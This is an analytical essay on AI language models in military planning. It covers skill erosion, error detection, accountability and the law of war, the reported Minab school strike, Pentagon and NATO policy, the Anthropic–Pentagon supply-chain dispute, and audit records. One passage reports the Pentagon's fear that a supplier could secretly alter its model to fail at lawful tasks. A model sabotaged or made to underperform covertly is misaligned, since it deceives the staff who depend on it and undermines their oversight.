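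Shaw and Nave cite similar research on endoscopy, in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Those doctors had already learned to diagnose, but a junior officer whose first port annex comes from a model may never learn to check one.

Dobos and colleagues worry that moral judgement also needs practice, and that officers may become worse at weighing how much danger to accept if software always proposes an answer. Their own experiment gives this little support, since people who ignore a tool's advice are still making the judgement themselves. The skill is more at risk where people follow the advice.

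Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, has warned that using AI changes how people use their brains, and that users must remain able to criticise its output. In March 2026, Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was working to preserve users' mental skills or even monitoring how AI affected them.

Regular practice without the tool is the obvious precaution, and it needn't cancel the time saved. Suppose an annex takes six hours by hand and one hour with a model. Six annexes then take 36 hours by hand and 6 with the model. If a junior officer writes one by hand and the other five with the model, the total is 11 hours, 25 fewer than writing them all by hand. The officer could then compare the annex written by hand with a model's version and look for mistakes in both.

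### Human staffs miss errors too

Staffs without AI tools also make mistakes. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, fewer than half of the human planners' options were viable. On the Vincennes, the crew was wrong even though the machine was right. A tool may still improve the plan if the people using it miss some of its errors but make fewer of their own.

Shaw and Nave's figures illustrate this. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, it raises average accuracy when

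25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.375.

Even a chatbot that was wrong on half the problems would have helped on average, although people caught few of its errors. But the average counts every problem equally, and some errors in a military order are much more serious than others. Leaving out a ban on entering the opponent's waters could start a battle, while misspelling a ship's name could not. A model's errors can also spread further, because headquarters that use the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas those working by hand will probably make different ones.

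The reply therefore supports using a tool that improves the whole staff's results, but it doesn't support the assumption that a human check makes the tool safe, because it depends on people being poor at finding mistakes. A headquarters that wants to rely on the reply should also run the planted-error exercise on orders that people wrote, and compare how many errors get through in each case.

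## Accountability: who answers for a plan a model helped to make

Suppose the relief force plans to strike the opponent's patrol boats in harbour before the loaded ships sail again. A model draws up a list of buildings to attack. An old record lists one of them as a fuel store, but it is now a clinic. The reviewers miss the error, the commander approves the list, and patients die. Several people and institutions may have to answer for the deaths, each for a different reason.

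### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who answers | What it depends on | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility in the military sense | The commander | The unit was under that officer's command | Reprimand or loss of command |
| Criminal liability | An individual of any rank | A crime, committed with the state of mind the law requires | Prison |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces acted | A breach of the state's legal duties | Compensation or an apology |
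| Supplier's liability | The company | A defect or a broken contract, and no legal shield | Damages or a lost contract |

In the military sense of accountability, a commander answers for whatever the unit does or fails to do. The US Navy removed the captain of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald after a collision in 2017, although he was asleep in his cabin at the time. This kind of responsibility doesn't require proof that the officer made the mistake, so AI hardly changes it.

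International lawyers use "command responsibility" more narrowly. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. This doesn't cover a model's mistake, because a model can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a person meant to attack civilians, or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. An honest mistake about the clinic would normally not be enough to convict. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which might cover an officer who approved the list knowing that nobody had checked it.

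A state can owe compensation even if no officer is guilty of anything. In 1999 American bombs meant for a Yugoslav military supply agency hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The United States paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, but nobody stood trial.

Suppliers are harder to hold liable. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that military contractors could not be held liable for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company had warned of dangers it knew about. It is uncertain how this rule would apply to a general-purpose language model, since nobody writes precise specifications for a product that answers questions on any subject.

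### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. For a planning tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
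2. Nobody foresaw the model's error.
3. Nobody controlled it, because the answer came from billions of numbers that no one set by hand.
4. Therefore nobody is fairly to blame for the harm.

The usual reply is that premises 2 and 3 concern the wrong event. The commander controlled the decision to rely on the model's answer, even if not the answer itself. Blame also doesn't require foreseeing the exact error. An officer who signs a long order from a model known to make mistakes should expect some of the facts in it to be wrong, even without knowing which ones. Similarly, a driver who knows the brakes are worn is to blame for a crash even if he couldn't predict where it would happen.

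This reply works less well for commanders who could not have known. Suppose superiors chose the tool, its tests went well, and two officers compared the target list with every database they could open. The note about the clinic was in another database that nobody had told them about. It would be unfair to blame this commander for the deaths. Courts have long recognised such cases. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of wrongly devastating northern Norway in 1944. The Soviet troops he expected to pursue him never came, but the tribunal judged his decision on the facts as they appeared to him at the time.

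Even if the commander is excused, others may still be responsible, including the people who kept the databases apart, approved the tests and decided how many reviewers the headquarters would have. Each may have done only a little wrong, and each can blame the others. The danger is that the most junior person who handled the list then takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

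In some cases, people will still die even though everyone took reasonable care. Such accidents also happened when armies planned with paper maps, so the argument does not establish a new kind of accountability gap. But models probably make the old problem worse, because they add a supplier, a retrieval system and continual updates, any of which can go wrong without the commander seeing it. A headquarters can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand who is responsible for each of these.

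### What the law of war asks of planners

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as binding.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, which include the patrol boats but not the clinic. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A fuel store beside a clinic may be a lawful target, yet unlawful to hit at noon with a large bomb. Precautions make these two duties achievable. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

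The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A major who passes on a model's list therefore shares this legal duty with the commander. The detailed precautions apply to attacks, not to a convoy timetable. But the treaty also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, which would cover routing the convoy through crowded fishing grounds.

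What is feasible depends largely on time. An escort's captain who sees a missile boat approaching may have a minute. The relief staff has much longer, because the loaded ships aren't due to sail again until hour 108. If the staff finishes its target list at hour 20, it has more than three days to get a new photograph of the clinic. Having a model write the list in ten seconds doesn't shorten that time, so a planner who skipped the photograph could hardly claim there was no time to get it.

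The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, treats decision-support systems as a separate problem from autonomous weapons, because a person still decides whether the output leads to an attack. The ICRC accepts that these systems could help to protect civilians, for example by bringing together information about who lives near a target. But it insists that people make the legal judgements and that software only support them. It also warns that faster decisions can leave people too little time to question what they see. Its position does not forbid a model from drafting a target list, but people must still verify the targets rather than treat the list as proof that this has been done.

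To meet these duties, a commander has to know what the target is, what evidence supports that, and how old the evidence is, but doesn't need to understand how a model computes its answers. "Fuel store, high confidence" is not enough because it omits the source and date of the evidence. "Fuel store, from a 2014 survey, no image since" gives both and shows that a recent image is missing. The commander also needs an estimate of civilian harm and its basis, and should know of any contrary evidence.

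Commanders can easily overlook what the tool does not do. A commander who believes that the software compares every record with recent images will ask fewer questions than one who knows that it only copies the records. Staff officers who know which it does can tell the commander in one sentence when they present the list.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The American missile strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises these questions. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The review was still unpublished in late September, so there were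 no official findings about AI or old data.

Officials involved in the review of the strike on an Iranian school told Bloomberg that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes further than the findings, in which AI is one cause among several.

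*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of the American reports by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, says that commercial images of the school from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. This corrects the earlier impression that US intelligence had never registered the change. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

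If these accounts are right, the institution cannot easily claim that nobody could have known, because the government had the information for seven years and anyone could have bought the images. An individual officer who saw only the main database could more plausibly make that claim. Staff thought the software was checking the data, while the supplier thought this was the customer's job, so perhaps nobody was doing it. The reports describe people who misunderstood what a tool was for, which a better model would not necessarily have prevented. They do not establish that a language model made any mistake.

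CCTV also reported that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the strike was American, but that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility as of September. Without a published inquiry, outsiders can't tell whether the failure was a crime, a breach of the duty to verify, or an accident.

### Rules for weapons and rules for planning

The best-known American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". That clearly excludes a model that writes a convoy timetable and, on a plain reading,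 also excludes a model that proposes targets for people to consider.

The boundary is less clear when a planning tool supplies targets to a weapon. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected. If an officer accepts a model's list with one click and missiles strike those coordinates, the officer has formally selected the targets. The directive does not define how much thought selecting a target requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where Scale AI's agents, which propose courses of action, would fall under the policy. The article also describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt them one by one and whether the commander who approved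 the original target would answer for the result.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the policy at the centre of the argument over military AI. No revised text seems to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to consult. Adding planning tools to the directive would be a large change, because its approval procedures suit a missile much better than a chatbot that changes every few months.

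The five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for all its AI also cover planning tools. Under them, personnel remain responsible for how AI is used, and its methods and data sources should be open to audit. Such principles are weak if nobody enforces them. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The White House memorandum that ordered the update has a section called "Accountability", which covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It holds commanders responsible for protecting rights in these areas but doesn't mention plans that fail.

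British policy covers more headquarters work, because the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It also has defence organisations appoint senior officers who are responsible for AI. An inquiry into a faulty British planning tool could therefore start with them. These officers answer for how their organisation manages AI, but the commander still answers for the plan.

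NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for clear human responsibility, and the 2026 edition of AJP-5 makes the commander responsible for the plan. But NATO can't prosecute anyone. If a multinational staff writes a convoy plan and ships from three countries carry it out, each country disciplines its own officers and may have to answer separately for what its ships did. The alliance could at least require a shared record of how the staff used a model, so that the national inquiries start from the same account.

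The UN General Assembly has taken the broadest view of military AI, with resolutions that cover decision support as well as weapons, but they do not bind states. In December 2024 it affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and in December 2025 it arranged further talks for 2026. Separate talks on a binding treaty concern autonomous weapons. The UN had hoped to conclude that treaty by 2026, but progress has been slow, and Just Security cites disagreement over definitions as one reason. A treaty that followed the current drafts would probably leave planning tools to the general law of war.

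### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began.

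Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department remove a product from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic objected that Claude might direct armed drones without human control or help with mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide what the armed forces do, and that a company should not have a veto. It also feared that a supplier with strong objections could alter its model to fail at a task the department considered lawful. That is a serious concern for a headquarters that depends on a model in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could have protected itself against secret changes to the software without rejecting written limits that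 both sides knew about.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, she objected to using wider government powers to punish a company for refusing a customer's terms and criticising that customer in public.

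On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling concerned what the company might do and did not find that it had sabotaged anything. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and the chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

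That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the department raised the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without expanding its legal and testing staff to match. With eight suppliers, one company's refusal is less likely to leave a planning staff without a tool, but it also does very little to restrain the armed forces.

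Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would have stopped a staff from using Claude to plan a convoy. Planners were still affected, because some, such as those at US Forces Japan, had been using Claude through Maven.

### Who should set the limits

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than any customer, and can act on them the same day. It is right to refuse work for which its product is too unreliable, and should be free to turn down a contract for a use it objects to on moral grounds. But nobody elected it, it can't see most classified work, and its competitors may accept the terms it refused. The limits a supplier sets are therefore a poor substitute for public rules, even if they are better than the rules in force.

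A legislature can bind every supplier and every headquarters at once, and voters can remove its members. But it is slow, and detailed rules about software would soon be out of date. The phrase "any lawful use" makes the legislature's role more important because it leaves the law as the only limit. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the department can rewrite or waive without asking Congress, so Congress would have to pass any firm rule that a person must approve certain attacks. The White House memorandum's rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies works against such limits. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording refers to companies able to block, disable or secretly change a system, so a court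 might read it more narrowly.

A commander can't set the outer limits, because the officer who wants the target struck by noon would also be deciding whether the rule applies. But commanders are well placed to add stricter limits. The brigade captains writing for the Modern War Institute want units to put their limits on AI into standing procedures before the pressure of an operation tests them. The relief commander might forbid anyone to add a building to the target list without a photograph from the past month. No company or parliament could sensibly write that rule, because how recent the photograph must be depends on the harbour.

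The legislature should decide what is forbidden to everyone, the supplier should state what its product can't do and remain free not to sell it, and the commander should decide how far to rely on it in a particular operation. The hard case is when a legislature permits something terrible. The supplier's refusal may then be the only obstacle, and a government that can punish the refusal can remove that obstacle. That is a good reason to protect the right to refuse, even for someone who thinks Anthropic drew its lines in the wrong place.

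### What a usable record contains

These rules do little good if nobody can reconstruct what happened. The record for the clinic on the target list might look like this.

| Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release, and the date of the last update | Did an update change the tool's behaviour? |
| Prompt | The officer's request and the tool's standing instructions | Did anyone ask how old the records were? |
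| Sources | The 2014 survey, plus whatever else the search returned | Was newer evidence available? |
| Output | The list exactly as the officer saw it | Did the display show the survey's date? |
| Changes | A captain deleted the note "no recent image" | Did the model or a person introduce the error? |
| Approval | The officer's name, the time, and the checks completed | Who accepted the risk, and on what basis? |

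The record needs a separate entry for the output because an investigator can't rely on reproducing it by running the prompt again. The model may answer differently, or the supplier may have withdrawn that version. For an agent, the record also needs to include every command the agent ran and every result that came back.

The times in a log are especially useful because they can show that a review was rushed. If an officer approved 90 buildings in 30 minutes, each one got 20 seconds on average, which a signature at the bottom of the list would conceal. But a log can't show what the officer was thinking, and a window left open for ten minutes doesn't prove that the officer was reading it. For decisions that put lives at risk, the approving officer should add a sentence or two on the reason and the risk accepted.

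A complete record of a headquarters' prompts would be very useful to an enemy who stole it. Officers who expect an inquiry to read every question may also stop asking naive ones, which are often useful. Keeping routine drafting logs for a short time, and full records only for the most important decisions, would ease both problems. Someone also has to decide who may delete a record, and the person whose approval it contains should not be allowed to.

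A record also has to reach the people who need it. If the reports about Minab are correct, the analysts' note about the school apparently did not reach them.
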